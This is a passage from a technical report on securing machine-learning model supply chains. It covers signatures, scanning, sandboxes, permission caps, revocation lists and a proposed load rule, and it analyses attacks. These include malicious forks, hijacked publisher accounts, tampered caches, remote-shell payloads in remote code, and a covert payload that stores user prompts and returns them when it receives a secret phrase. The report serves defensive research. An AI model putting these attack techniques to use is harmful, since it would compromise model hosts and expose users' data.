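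Intel and AMD don't promise protection against this kind of physical access. An attack requires somebody to open a server, install the device, and control software on the machine, which is difficult in a well-guarded data centre. A broker can lower the risk further by accepting evidence only from registered machines at known sites. The danger is greater when a publisher ships its weights to a customer's own building, where the customer's administrators have full access to the hardware. The CC Summit talk addresses this case.

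Attestation has other limits even if nobody tampers with the hardware. It describes the software a virtual machine started with, so if a payload takes over the server later, the original measurements stay the same and fresh evidence can still pass the check. A firmware fix, on the other hand, changes the measurements of an uncompromised machine, and the broker will withhold the key until somebody registers the new reference values.

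## Joining scan, signature and sandbox in one admission decision

A company could install every system described so far and still have no single rule for whether to load a model. Its scanner would label the files, its signature tool would accept or reject the signer, and its sandbox would apply the same limits whatever the other two had found. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose a program, which they call a promotion gate, that turns such findings into one decision. A model must pass the gate before entering any environment the organisation trusts, whether for training, fine-tuning or deployment.

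The proposal is a four-page workshop position paper with an evaluation plan but no results, and Tan and colleagues don't report building the gate. They describe a full paper as the next step, but none appears to be out yet, and Liu and Tsai still cited the workshop version in October 2026.

### Claims, evidence and three outcomes

A model arrives at the gate with two sets of claims. Training claims describe the datasets, training code, installed software, settings, hardware and logs behind the model. Release claims cover what a consumer needs to know before using it, including the file format, any custom code, the results of scans and basic tests, and the access to networks, files and GPUs that the model requires. Signatures made through Sigstore tie claims to the model's digest, so nobody can pass them off as claims about different files.

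The gate then works through four steps:

1. It checks that the claims are well formed and that its policy allows the file format. A policy can exclude pickle, for example.
2. It verifies signatures and provenance statements, if the model has any.
3. It scans the model files and software packages without running them.
4. For high-risk models, it can also use observations from a sandbox, such as an attempt to contact a server or start another program.

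At the end, the gate allows, quarantines or blocks the model and records the reasons. The sandbox observations are optional because a robust sandbox takes a lot of engineering. An organisation that already runs a sandbox can connect it to the gate. Otherwise, the gate decides from the first three steps.

Quarantine is a practical answer to the shortage of signatures. In the paper's example, a team downloads an unsigned third-party checkpoint in a format that can run code. The gate quarantines it and lists what is missing, what the scan found and what would help, such as converting the file or supplying a signature. The team can then load the model in a sandbox, and if the model tries to start a program or contact a server, the gate blocks it.

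Tan and colleagues don't give a rule for when to quarantine a model and when to block it. The model in their example breaks the format policy and still goes into quarantine, so two organisations could follow the paper and treat the same model differently.

They plan to test the gate on malicious software packages, malicious models collected from Hugging Face, and models with backdoors. They will measure coverage as the share of attack steps that trigger at least one policy. A gate that quarantined every unsigned model would score well on this measure without detecting any attacks. This problem would show up in the two other planned measures, false alarms on harmless models and exceptions people make to the policy, so readers of a future full paper should look at all three together.

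### Which evidence a gate should accept

An admission gate relies on results that other programs produced earlier. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026) studied when it is safe to reuse such results in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*. They looked at organisations releasing their own AI systems, where teams reuse old test results to save time, but a gate that reuses a scan result has the same problem.

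A check's result is accepted only if it meets six conditions. It must be signed by someone authorised to run that check. It must refer to the current rules for the check, the intended use of the system and the exact digests of everything the check depends on. It must also be recent enough and be a pass.

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla tested three gates against nine manipulations and faults. The gate that trusted the program scheduling the checks stopped one. The gate that only verified signatures stopped three. It accepted an expired result, a result from another deployment and a result signed by the model's own team. The gate with all six conditions stopped eight. The researchers designed both this gate and the manipulations, so its score mainly shows that each condition works as intended. Still, the signature-only gate's failures clearly show the risk of treating any valid signature as approval.

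The remaining manipulation, which passed all three gates, changed something that the check depended on but that nobody had listed as a dependency.

*Agentic process evidence* (2026) proposes a similar gate for the work of AI agents. The gate requires an authorised signer and a particular type of claim, compares the claim with an outcome it obtained independently, and blocks when evidence is missing. The paper also warns that GitHub treats a required check as satisfied when it reports "skipped", so a gate built there must report a failure whenever it can't run.

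According to *The Custody Envelope Threshold* (2026), Hugging Face's integration with Microsoft's Azure cloud already requires Safetensors, restricts `trust_remote_code` and scans models before customers can import them. These rules avoid most of the difficulty by restricting models that can run their own code. A gate that admits remote code also needs rules for what that code may do when it runs.

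### The earlier systems side by side

The table compares the promotion gate with the systems from the preceding discussion.

| Case | What it checks | When | Which bytes it binds | What it enforces | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's scanners | Malware and dangerous imports | After upload | The uploaded file, but with no documented link from verdict to digest | Nothing at loading | A warning on the model's page |
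| OpenSSF signatures | Signer and list of files | When a user runs the tool | Every file that the signer didn't exclude | Nothing by themselves | The tool reports an error |
| KServe proposal | Digest, signer and model name | After or during download | All downloaded files | Whether the model server starts | The server doesn't start, or KServe only records a warning |
| PickleBall | Imports and calls in a pickle file | During loading | None, because the policy belongs to a library class | A list of permitted calls | A security exception |
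| RE-MOAT | System calls | During loading or inference | None, because the list belongs to a framework and phase | Nothing | A log entry |
| gVisor or a small virtual machine | Requests for host resources | While the model runs | None | The operator's limits | The request fails |
| NVIDIA's confidential containers | Hardware, guest software and server image | Before the server gets the model's key | The server's software | Who can decrypt the model | The server gets no key |
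| Promotion gate | Claims, format and scan results | Before the model enters a trusted environment | The files named in the claims | Entry to that environment | Quarantine or a block |

The systems that identify exact model files (OpenSSF signatures, the KServe proposal and the promotion gate) have little or no control over what those files do later. PickleBall and the sandboxes limit what a model does, but they apply the same limits to any files of the right kind. To join the controls, the limits on the process that loads a model must depend on the decision made about its particular files.

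Tan and colleagues don't explain how the gate's decision reaches the loader, what happens when a publisher asks for more access than the consumer wants to give, or how to withdraw a model after admitting it. The requirements, load rule and worked example below are original to this report and combine the parts described so far. They illustrate the kind of framework that Siddiq and colleagues called for, but nobody has built or tested this version.

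### One digest for the scan, the signature and the load

The scan record, the signature and the loader must all refer to the same root digest. Otherwise a scanner could clear one version of a model, the publisher could sign a later one, and the loader could open a file that someone altered after that. Every check would have succeeded even though none of them covered the file that ran. The gate should also compute the digest from the files themselves, because an attacker can write any digest into a record.

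The root digest has to cover everything the loader reads, including the chat template and configuration. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* explains that people tend to leave these two out because they think of them as code they will keep editing. Including them means that every edit needs a new manifest, scan and signature. This is inconvenient, but it takes little time for a small text file because a scanner can reuse its results for the unchanged weights.

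A quantized model has a different digest from the original weights, so it needs its own signature and scan. That signature and scan are enough to admit it if the only concern is harm to the host.

*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* leaves open whether publishers should sign the encrypted or the decrypted files. A joint admission decision requires signatures on the decrypted files, because the loader opens those and a scanner can't examine the encrypted ones.

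Operators may want to save time by checking only a random sample of a large model. Suppose the model consists of N blocks, an attacker has changed m of them, and the operator checks k. The chance of detecting the change is

P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k) ≤ km/N

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Liu and Tsai use this standard result to argue against partial checks of quantized models. It applies here too. A 14 GB model has 14,000 blocks of 1 MB, and a malicious Python file may occupy only one of them. Checking 1,400 blocks would then find it with a probability of 10%. The rule therefore requires a digest of the complete model.

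### Code and packages from elsewhere

The files in a repository are often only part of what runs. An `auto_map` entry can point to Python code in another repository, the model's own code can download more files, and nearly all such code imports packages that the publisher didn't write. Siddiq and colleagues' third scenario, S3, includes tampering with these dependencies. The publisher must therefore sign a list of digests for each outside file and package. The consumer can pin the packages already installed on the server by specifying the server's container image by digest.

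Such lists are easy to get wrong. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla examined 714 public projects that use DVC, a tool that reruns a step of a machine-learning pipeline only when one of its declared inputs changes. Of the steps that run a Python program, 54% left out at least one local code file that the program used. In 3.3% of recorded changes, the tool would have reused an old result even though undeclared code or configuration had changed. At least one such change occurred in 31% of the projects.

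The researchers read 40 of these cases. In 36 the missing dependency was real, and in 14 the change plausibly affected the result. The figures are for training and evaluation pipelines, so the rate may differ for model repositories. But people who write remote code list their dependencies in much the same way and have no obvious reason to be more careful.

A program can fill most of the gaps by following each file's imports. In the DVC projects, this reduced the share of changes with an outdated result from 3.3% to 0.4%. The program can't reliably find files whose names the code computes at runtime, so a malicious author could still hide a download from it.

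The sandbox can catch downloads that the import analysis misses. The consumer fetches everything on the signed list in advance, then loads the model in a process with no outgoing network access, so any attempt to download something else fails. This exposes an honest publisher's omission in the first test and prevents a malicious publisher from delivering a payload through an unlisted download.

### Permissions that both sides accept

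Tan and colleagues let the publisher state which permissions a model needs. A publisher knows this better than anyone else, but a malicious one could ask for everything. The consumer should therefore set a cap, and the sandbox should grant only what appears on both lists:

G = R ∩ C

R is the set of permissions the publisher requests, C is the consumer's cap, and G is the set the model receives. For an invented model called `demo-chat`, the sets might look like this:

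| Permission | Publisher requests | Consumer allows | Model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the model folder | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Write to a private temporary folder | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Use the GPU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Answer incoming requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Connect to `updates.example.com` | Yes | No | No |
| Start other programs | No | Yes | No |

G cannot contain anything outside C, whatever the publisher signs. Someone who steals the publisher's key can request network access, but the consumer's servers won't grant it if C excludes it.

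The publisher's request still has two uses. It can make the sandbox tighter than the consumer's general cap, as in the last row of the table, without requiring the consumer to study each model. It also makes changes visible. If the publisher requests network access for a model whose previous version needed none, somebody should find out why.

The publisher has to sign the permission request together with the model's root digest. Otherwise, an attacker who altered the files could attach another model's request for broader permissions and get every permission up to the cap.

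When a request exceeds the cap, the gate should quarantine the model until a test shows that it works without the extra permission. For `demo-chat`, the company finds that the model contacts that address only to check for updates and loads normally when the connection fails.

Both sides also have to describe permissions in the same terms, or a program can't compare the lists. The actions in MOAT, such as reading a particular folder or opening a network connection, could be a starting point. A publisher could begin with the list for PyTorch loading and add only what the custom code needs.

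### Revocation after a violation

Under the signed request, a violation is any attempt by the model to do something outside R. The publisher has stated that the model doesn't need to do this, so either the statement is wrong or someone has added hostile code. If `demo-chat` tries to contact `updates.example.com`, the sandbox blocks the connection but lets the model continue, because the publisher declared that connection. If it tries to start another program, that is a violation, even though the consumer's cap would have allowed it.

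Digregorio and colleagues allow for a violation to raise an alert or halt the model. A joint system needs to go further, because the same files may be running on a hundred other servers. After a violation, it would take these steps:

1. The sandbox refuses the action and stops the model server.
2. It sends the gate a signed violation record with the model's root digest, the digest of the permissions in force, the attempted action and the time.
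3. The gate adds the root digest to a revocation list.
4. Every server consults the list before loading a model, and servers already running those files stop.

Revoking a digest blocks only one exact set of files. An attacker could change a single byte to get a new digest, which would need a new signature and scan. This is a serious obstacle for an attacker who can't sign, but one who has stolen the publisher's login can sign again. The list must therefore also allow a signer to be revoked from a given date. Sigstore's log records the time of each signing, so the consumer could still accept models that the publisher signed before the theft.

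An attacker may also try to keep servers from receiving a new list. To guard against this, the gate should sign each list and give it a short lifetime, perhaps an hour, after which servers refuse to load anything until they get a new one. As with enforce mode in the KServe proposal, an outage would then prevent new servers from starting.

Other organisations could benefit from violation reports too. For quantized models, Liu and Tsai suggest that independent checkers publish their results in an append-only log, so that nobody can quietly remove an unfavourable one. The same kind of log could hold violation reports. Each organisation would have to decide whose reports to believe, because a company could file a false one to get a competitor's model taken out of service.

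Digregorio and colleagues traced a socket to a supporting library, which suggests that harmless models will sometimes cause violations. Publishers should test a model under its own request before signing it. The list still needs a way to remove an entry, and removal should also require a signature.

### The load rule

Together, the requirements give this rule for loading a set of files f at time t:

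Load(f, t) ⇔ Signed(d, t) ∧ Scanned(d, t) ∧ Pinned(d) ∧ d ∉ V(t) ∧ Confined(R(d) ∩ C)

Here d = H(f) is the root digest of the files the loader is about to open, and the symbol ∧ means "and". The conditions are as follows:

- **Signed(d, t):** a signer whom the consumer has approved for this model, and whom nobody has revoked, signed the manifest, the dependency list and the permission request for d.
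- **Scanned(d, t):** an approved scanner examined every file behind d, supported all their formats, found nothing, and did so recently enough.
- **Pinned(d):** the dependency list gives a digest for all outside code, and the copies on the server match.
- **d ∉ V(t):** d is not on the current revocation list V.
- **Confined(R(d) ∩ C):** a sandbox that limits the process to the permissions on both lists is already in force.

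The rule fails closed, so the gate treats any condition it can't evaluate as false. A missing scan and a scan that found malware both prevent loading, but they should lead to different outcomes. The gate can block a model when a condition is definitely false, for example because its digest is on the revocation list, and quarantine it when evidence is missing. Tan and colleagues leave this distinction open.

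The last condition makes the sandbox part of the decision. If a server can't apply the required limits, perhaps because an administrator turned off gVisor to install a new GPU driver, the model doesn't load there even if it passed both the signature check and the scan.

### A 14 GB model from upload to first prediction

Suppose a company wants to use KServe to serve a model called `demo-chat`. The model consists of 14 GB of weights in Safetensors, a configuration, a tokenizer, a chat template and a Python file, `modeling_demo.py`, that defines its network. The table shows what happens to the model in each of seven steps.

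| Step | What happens | Record passed on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Publish | The publisher uploads the files and signs for them | A manifest with root digest `c85e...`, a dependency list and a permission request |
| 2. Scan | A scanner examines every file, including the Python file | A scan record with the digest, tools, versions, formats covered and date |
| 3. Admit | The company's gate checks the records and works out the permissions | An admission record with the digest, the granted permissions and an expiry date |
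| 4. Schedule | Kubernetes confirms that the pod has a valid admission record and starts it in the sandbox | A pod description with the admission record and the digest of the server's image |
| 5. Download | The storage initializer hashes the files as they arrive and compares the root digest with `c85e...` | A verification record and a read-only folder |
| 6. Load | The server checks the revocation list, then imports `modeling_demo.py` and reads the weights | A sandbox log with no violations |
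| 7. Serve | The model answers its first request | An attestation, if users want proof of the model and its permissions |

All the records can use the layout of OpenSSF signatures, with each record's type added. The gate can then reject a scan record where an admission record is required, even if the scan record's signature is valid.

In step 2, the company can't rely on the usual model scanners, because most of them ignore Python files. It would need source-code tools like those Siddiq and colleagues used, preferably with a test load in a system such as ModelShield. If the hub's scan record doesn't cover `modeling_demo.py`, the gate quarantines the model until the company runs its own scan of the file.

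Step 3 happens once per version. The admission record lists a single digest, so the company's servers keep loading that version after the publisher uploads a new one. The new version has to go through the gate before the servers can load it.

If the weights were in pickle format, the admission record would also have to contain the digest of a load policy. In PickleBall, the application that loads the model chooses which policy to apply, according to Kellas and colleagues. A server could therefore apply the policy whose digest is in the record and refuse any other.

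Step 6 contains a less obvious gap between check and use. Transformers copies a repository's Python files into its own cache and imports them from there, but the storage initializer has verified only the original files. The pod should therefore start with an empty cache in its private temporary folder, where no other program can write.

The server must also repeat the digest check if it restarts, since Kubernetes doesn't run the storage initializer again.

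The checks at startup should add little time. Kliukovkin's synthetic 14 GB model, loaded from a bucket, took 138 seconds from pod creation to first prediction. This didn't include preparing a large model on a GPU, which would take longer. Hashing the files as they arrive would add almost nothing. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's gate needed about 42 microseconds to check each record on a laptop, so the handful of records here would take less than a millisecond, apart from any network requests. More work comes earlier, when publishers write dependency lists and permission requests, and when somebody investigates a quarantined model.

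### The three attacks under the load rule

The table applies the rule to the malicious fork (S1), the hijacked account (S2) and tampering in transit or in a cache (S3). In each case, the attacker has added code to `modeling_demo.py` that opens a remote command line.

| Attack | Control that stops it | If that control is absent |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | The list of approved signers, because the attacker can only sign under another name | The attacker's signature passes, and the scan and sandbox are the only defences left |
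| S2 | A signing key kept apart from the hub account, or the sandbox if the thief can sign | Without a separate key, the hostile version gets a valid signature. Without the sandbox, it also gets all of the server's access |
| S3 | The digest check on the downloaded files | The scan record and signature remain valid for the original files while the server runs the altered ones |

S1 succeeds when the victim wants the fork. Somebody at the company may believe it is an improved version and add the attacker to the approved signers. The scan may then miss the payload, since nobody has shown that existing tools reliably find hostile code in a repository's Python files. But the sandbox blocks the payload when it tries to connect to the attacker. If the attacker's permission request didn't list the connection, the attempt is also a violation, and the gate revokes the model on every server.

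A careful attacker would include the connection in the request so that the attempt doesn't count as a violation, but the request would then exceed the company's cap and the gate would quarantine the model before it runs. An attacker who leaves the connection out risks revocation. If the company had no cap, the attacker could declare the access and receive it.

In S2, the company can't tell from the signer's name that the new version is hostile, because the signer is approved. Servers already running `demo-chat` are safe until the company admits the new version, because their admission record lists the old digest. If the scan misses the payload, the sandbox is the last control. At the first sandbox violation, the company should revoke the publisher's identity as well as the files. Without a revocation list, the company would stop one server but continue to start others with the same hostile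 model.

For S3, which check can detect the attack depends on where the attacker makes the change. The digest check catches a file altered on a mirror or in the bucket. An altered package from a compromised package server does not change the model's root digest, so only the dependency list can reveal it. Without that list, the package would pass every check until it did something the sandbox forbids, much like the undeclared dependency that passed all three of Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's gates.

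One kind of payload would get past the sandbox in both S1 and S2. Code inside the model server can read users' prompts, because the server needs them to produce answers. Malicious code could store those prompts in memory and return them as a reply when the attacker, posing as an ordinary user, sends a secret phrase. The sandbox would report no violation, because the server would open no connection and touch no forbidden file. The company could limit the loss by running a separate server for each customer. Preventing it would require finding the code before admission or using models that don't need remote code.

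## Which decisions can be automated, and which still need a person

A program can evaluate every condition in the load rule, but a person has to supply the lists and limits it uses. Someone has to approve the signers, set the cap on permissions, notice when a policy is out of date and decide what happens to models in quarantine. Researchers have automated parts of these decisions.

### Whom to trust as a signer

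Software can already verify a signature, compare the signer's identity with the expected one and look for an entry in the public log. A gate could also record who signed the previous version of a model and block the next version if the signer has changed.

None of this establishes that the expected identity is the right one. Somebody has to find out whether `release@example.com` belongs to the developers of `demo-chat`, and download counts and verified badges are poor substitutes for that check. The fake privacy filter had a high download count. Siddiq and colleagues point out that Hugging Face's verified badge confirms who an organisation is but does not show that anyone audited its models. Tan and colleagues make the signing identity an optional part of a model's release claims and expect many models to arrive without reliable provenance.

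A program could find a publisher's signing identity if publishers listed their identities on their own websites in a standard form. IBM already lists its identity, but in documentation written for people. Deciding whether a publisher deserves trust is harder to automate, because it depends on how well the publisher protects its accounts and how it handled its last security incident. Known thefts of publishers' accounts are also too rare for a program to learn much from them.

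An experiment could test how well people make this choice. Engineers would pick a model for a task from a set of pages that includes forks signed by strangers. One group would see only a "signed" badge, another would see the signer's name, and a third would get a warning when the signer differs from the original publisher. The experiment would measure the share of each group that approves a fork. Participants should not know that the study concerns security, because people who expect an attack look harder for one.

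### Which permissions a model needs

A sandbox policy can come from the model's source code, from observed runs or from the publisher's own statement.

Researchers have automated code analysis for ordinary Linux programs. Confine generates a system-call filter for the programs in a container, and sysfilter does so for individual compiled programs. *Automating Seccomp Filter Generation for Linux Applications* (2020) presents Chestnut, which finds the system calls a program can make, either during compilation or by analysing the finished binary, and writes a seccomp filter that blocks the rest. An optional second stage monitors the program as it runs and tightens the filter.

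On 18 widely used applications, Chestnut blocked an average of 302 system calls (86.5%) with the compiler and 288 (82.5%) with binary analysis. These percentages imply a total of about 349 calls, so the average application could still use about 47 or 61. The filters prevented the exploitation of more than 62% of 175 known kernel flaws that attackers reach through system calls. The rest stayed exploitable, presumably because the applications need the calls involved.

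These figures don't measure how often a filter breaks harmless programs. A filter that blocked every call would score 100% on both, but no program would run. For a model server, how often a filter breaks harmless programs is at least as important as the other two measures.

Less of this work transfers to models with remote code than one might expect from the figures. Chestnut analyses compiled code, but a `modeling_` file is Python text, which the compiled Python interpreter executes. Some Python scripts need to open sockets and start other programs, so a filter derived from the interpreter's binary has to permit both, and a payload could then open a remote shell. A useful analysis would need to start with the Python files and follow their calls into the compiled libraries. JARVIS, which Siddiq and colleagues used, could do the first half.

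Chestnut's two-stage design transfers to machine-learning models. Code analysis produces a generous list of allowed system calls, and test runs then show which of them a model doesn't use. Removing those calls carries some risk, because a model may need one of them only for an unusual input.

| Source of the policy | Example | Result so far | Typical mistakes | Work left for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
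| Source code | PickleBall | Rejected 51 of 252 harmless models | Overlooks data added at runtime, and permits functions that no model uses | Editing libraries that the analysis can't parse |
| Observed runs | MOAT | No false alarms on models from standard frameworks | Omits rare harmless behaviour, or records unsafe behaviour as normal | Checking every new entry |
| Publisher's statement | Promotion gate | None yet | The publisher forgets a permission or asks for too many | Setting the cap and judging requests above it |

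Digregorio and colleagues regard further automation of MOAT's manual check as an engineering effort and leave it out of their study. That view seems optimistic, because the analyst has to imagine how a hostile model could abuse each entry. This kind of check exposed the unsafe Keras layer.

Ali and Case have automated a similar task for ModelShield. They give a language model, GPT-5.5, a description of normal behaviour and the recorded system calls of models that ModelShield passed. GPT-5.5 picks out suspicious sequences, and a person reviews each one before it becomes a new attack pattern. A language model could draft entries for MOAT's list of permitted actions in the same way, but mistakes would be more dangerous there. A bad attack pattern causes false alarms or detects nothing, whereas a bad entry on MOAT's list lets every model do something that should be blocked.

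The three sources can also check one another. Suppose a company compares them for `demo-chat`:

| Permission | Found in the code | Seen in test runs | Requested by the publisher | What the gate does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the model folder | Yes | Yes | Yes | Grants it |
| Start other programs | Unclear | No | No | Refuses it |
| Save compiled GPU code to a cache | No | Yes | No | Asks a person |
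| Read files outside the model folder | No | No | Yes | Asks a person |

In the third row, the publisher may have tested only on a machine without a GPU, where the library never writes to the cache. If the gate applied the signed request without a test run, the cache write would count as a violation, and the company would revoke a harmless model on all its servers.

To compare the methods fairly, researchers could apply all three to the same sample of repositories with remote code. On Hugging Face, 64.4% of such models generate text, while ModelScope has many for scientific work, so the sample should include both. The researchers would use half of each model's normal tasks to build the policy and the other half to test it. They would count the harmless actions each policy blocks, the permissions no task uses, the inserted payloads that succeed and the minutes of human work per model.

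### When an old policy no longer applies

Each policy is specific to a model and particular versions of its libraries. Most updates seem to do little harm, since MOAT's lists and PickleBall's policies kept working after the updates used in their tests. A person still has to notice when an update does cause a problem.

Dhekne (2026), in *Modelstamp*, presents a Python library that detects such changes before a model loads. When a developer saves a model, Modelstamp writes a manifest beside it with the file's SHA-256 digest, the Python version, the platform and the versions of up to nine packages. Fixed rules decide which packages are relevant. For a scikit-learn model, they are scikit-learn, NumPy, SciPy and joblib. Before loading, Modelstamp checks the digest and then computes the set of packages that have changed:

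D = { p ∈ R : v(p) ≠ v′(p) }

R is the set of relevant packages, v(p) is the version of package p in the manifest, and v′(p) is the installed version. A missing package counts as changed. Dhekne uses the term "environment drift" for any such difference, and for a change of Python version or platform.

Dhekne tested 14 drift scenarios. In ten, a relevant package changed, for example scikit-learn from 1.5.1 to 1.5.2, and Modelstamp named the right package each time. In the other four, the environment stayed the same or only unrelated packages changed, as many as six at once, and Modelstamp reported no relevant change. Dhekne stresses that these results show the program follows its own rules and do not measure a detection rate.

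Modelstamp would need extending for most of the models discussed here, because PyTorch and TensorFlow are not among its nine packages and it doesn't record GPU driver versions. By default, it warns about drift but still loads the model. A policy can also go out of date without drift. When the Keras flaw CVE-2025-1550 became public, the software on an affected server hadn't changed, but a policy that relied on Keras's safe mode was no longer adequate.

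Developers can protect the manifest with HMAC and a shared secret key. Dhekne tested eight attacks on the model and its manifest:

| What the attacker does | Result |
|---|---|
| Alters the model but not the manifest | Rejected |
| Edits the digest in an unsigned manifest | Rejected |
| Replaces a signed model and manifest with unsigned ones | Rejected when the user requires a key |
| Signs the replacement with an untrusted key | Rejected |
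| Replaces the model and an unsigned manifest together | Accepted |
| Edits the model's description in an unsigned manifest | Accepted |
| Signs a replacement with the shared key | Accepted |
| Restores an older model with its valid manifest | Accepted |

All eight results matched Dhekne's predictions, including the four acceptances, which are known limits of the design. The last two acceptances matter most for load policies. An attacker who takes over one server gets the shared key and can forge manifests for all the others. An attacker who restores an old model might cause a drift warning if the libraries have changed since, but the model would still load under the default setting. A public-key signature would prevent the forgery, and a revocation list or a pinned digest would stop the old model from loading.

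After every library release, a gate could automatically generate a new PickleBall policy and test it on a set of harmless models. If the new policy adds no permissions and the models still work, nobody needs to look at it. A person should review any new permission, because an attacker who has compromised the library could have added it.

An automatic check could be tested on past releases. Researchers would take two years of a framework's updates and security notices and determine for each whether the old policy blocked harmless models or had become unsafe. They could then count how many of these cases the check detects and how many needless reviews it triggers.

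### What to do with a quarantined model

A program could carry out some of the remedies that Tan and colleagues' gate lists for a quarantined model. It could request a missing scan, convert a pickle file to Safetensors inside a sandbox, or install a missing package and repeat a test run. Repeating the run with the package installed can change the verdict, as it did for five malicious models in ModelShield's test.

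The difficult cases are findings that could be innocent or hostile. In an earlier study, Casey and colleagues loaded models under observation, looked for suspicious system calls and had people review the results. Ali and Case report that 84% of the models flagged in that study were harmless. A reviewer has to work out why a model opened a socket, and Digregorio and colleagues estimate that one such check can take hours.

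Tan and colleagues plan to measure the share of quarantine records that contain usable guidance and how often people make exceptions to the policy. Neither figure measures whether reviewers decide correctly. For example, a reviewer might follow a record's guidance to convert the weights to Safetensors and still release a model whose Python file contains the payload.

A better test would give reviewers a queue of models that the researchers already know to be harmful or harmless. Some reviewers would see only a final label, and others would see the full record. The researchers would count the harmful models released, the harmless models blocked and the minutes spent. The queue should contain long runs of harmless models, as a real one would, because reviewers' attention is likely to fall when nearly every case is a false alarm.

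### How false alarms and reassuring names affect people

To learn what developers find difficult, Siddiq and colleagues searched forums and code repositories for the names of the two trust flags. They kept 612 discussions: 297 proposed code changes, 222 issue reports, 39 posts from Hugging Face's forum, and 27 each from GitHub discussions and Stack Overflow. Two of the researchers screened the material for relevance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.50. This statistic compares the observed agreement pₒ with the agreement pₑ expected by chance:

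κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The two therefore achieved half of the possible agreement beyond chance, which counts as moderate. The study reports this figure for the screening in its methods section, but for the later sorting into themes in its limitations section. A senior researcher settled disagreements in both steps. The discussions are good evidence that certain problems exist, but not of how common they are.

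Many developers complained that models failed to load, often because a higher-level function didn't pass on the trust flag or a hosting service blocked remote code. Some wanted to avoid the flag for security reasons or because a benchmark's rules forbade it. They copied repositories, edited the model's files or changed the loading library to get past the requirement. This can leave them worse off, because copied code runs as ordinary local code, without a prompt, and doesn't get its author's later fixes.

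False alarms can also lead people to disable a control. When PyTorch's restricted loader blocks a harmless model, turning off the restriction is easier than judging whether the blocked item is safe. Flair's developers turned it off for all their users, including those who never saw an error, and PickleBall's rejections could lead people to do the same. Labels such as "Unsafe" don't block a model, but Digregorio and colleagues warn in their study of loading flaws that putting them on harmless Keras models can cause alert fatigue, so that people take later warnings less seriously. None of these studies measured how many false alarms people tolerate before they turn a control off.

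Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed people to see how they react to settings with reassuring names. The results cover only the 53 of 62 participants who had loaded or shared models. Most worked in machine learning, and nine were security specialists. The researchers did not tell participants that the survey was about security. They showed each participant four short scripts and asked how comfortable they would be running them, on a scale from 1 to 10.

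| Setting | Average comfort | Worried that the model could run arbitrary code |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, `safe_mode=False` | 4.5 | 44 of 53 |
| Keras, `safe_mode=True` | 7.8 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=False` | 5.9 | 28 of 53 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=True` | 7.0 | 13 of 53 |

Both increases in comfort are statistically significant, and the one for Keras is much larger. Some increase is reasonable, since the restricted settings are safer. But only eight people, half of them security specialists, still worried about code execution in Keras's safe mode, which the same researchers had bypassed in several ways. Google's security team conceded to the researchers that `safe_mode` was "maybe a poor name".

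The name may not explain the whole difference between the two frameworks. Participants learned from the survey that the restricted PyTorch setting requires them to get the model's code separately, which is a real risk and could have lowered their ratings. The sample is also small, and the researchers recruited it through social media and personal contacts. Still, 39 of the 53 participants said they would be more comfortable loading models from a hub that scans its files, so a "Safe" label on an unexamined file could mislead many people.

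### Why the published results cannot be added together

The published miss rates for ModelAudit and ModelShield can't be multiplied to estimate how many malicious models would get past both. ModelAudit missed 7% in one test and ModelShield missed 44% in another, which would give a combined rate of about 3%, but the tests used different models. ModelAudit's 7% comes from 41 models that ModelShield had caught, so ModelShield's miss rate on those models is zero, not 44%. Multiplying also assumes that the tools fail independently, but a payload that waits for a certain date would get past every tool that relies on a short test run.

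Estimates of how many models on Hugging Face are malicious vary just as widely. Digregorio and colleagues cite figures from Protect AI, whose scanner flags issues as unsafe or suspicious. Ali and Case cite MalHug, an earlier system that looks for malicious code in model files and dataset-loading scripts.

| Source | Examined | Flagged or confirmed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, to April 2025 | 1.41 million repositories | 51,700 models with unsafe or suspicious issues | 1 in 27 |
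| MalHug | 705,000 models | 91 malicious | 1 in 7,700 |
| ModelShield | 105,000 models | 41 malicious | 1 in 2,560 |
| RE-MOAT | 77,974 files | 23 malicious | 1 in 3,390 |

Most of the gap between Protect AI's total and the others probably comes from what each counts. Protect AI counts suspicious imports, while ModelShield counts only harmful actions.

Studies disagree even when they use the same files, partly because they label them differently, as the RE-MOAT study did with PickleBall's test set. But different labels can't explain the gap in Fickling's results. Ali and Case found that it detected 2 of the 84 malicious models and flagged all 252 harmless ones, while in the RE-MOAT comparison it detected all 80 malicious models and flagged 96 of 254 harmless ones. Ali and Case attribute their result to Fickling failing to parse PyTorch's archives and crashing on some instructions. Fickling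 can also restrict a file during loading instead of scanning it, so the two teams may have tested different modes.

Few of the tests include an attacker who adapts to the defence. Ali and Case assume that attackers can test their files against static scanners before uploading them, but not against ModelShield. ModelShield detected all 29 published evasion techniques in their test, most of which researchers had designed to get past file scanners. It observes system calls through eBPF, which, unlike `ptrace`, the model's process can't detect. A payload can still evade ModelShield by waiting before it acts. Tan and colleagues say that their gate may not stop adaptive attackers.

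### What a shared benchmark would contain

A benchmark for the combined system should start with complete repositories, because a set of weight files can't test signatures, remote code or dependencies. It would need these parts:

- **Harmless models with tasks.** Each model must load and give the right answers. Some should legitimately need unusual permissions, such as a GPU cache or a local socket.
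- **Attacks at every entry point.** These include the malicious fork, the hijacked account and the altered cache, along with a stolen signing key, a restored old version and a payload that waits.
- **Labels for effects.** Each attack's label would state what it does, for example "prints a message", "writes a file" or "sends data to a server". Researchers could then score a tool under any definition of "malicious".
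- **A sequence of changes.** Libraries get updates, publishers release new versions and researchers disclose flaws, so the benchmark can test whether old policies and scan results expire when they should.
- **People.** Engineers choose signers and permissions and work through the quarantine queue, without knowing which models are hostile.
- **Adaptive attackers.** A separate team gets the complete system and a fixed amount of time to defeat it. The defenders can't change anything once the team starts.

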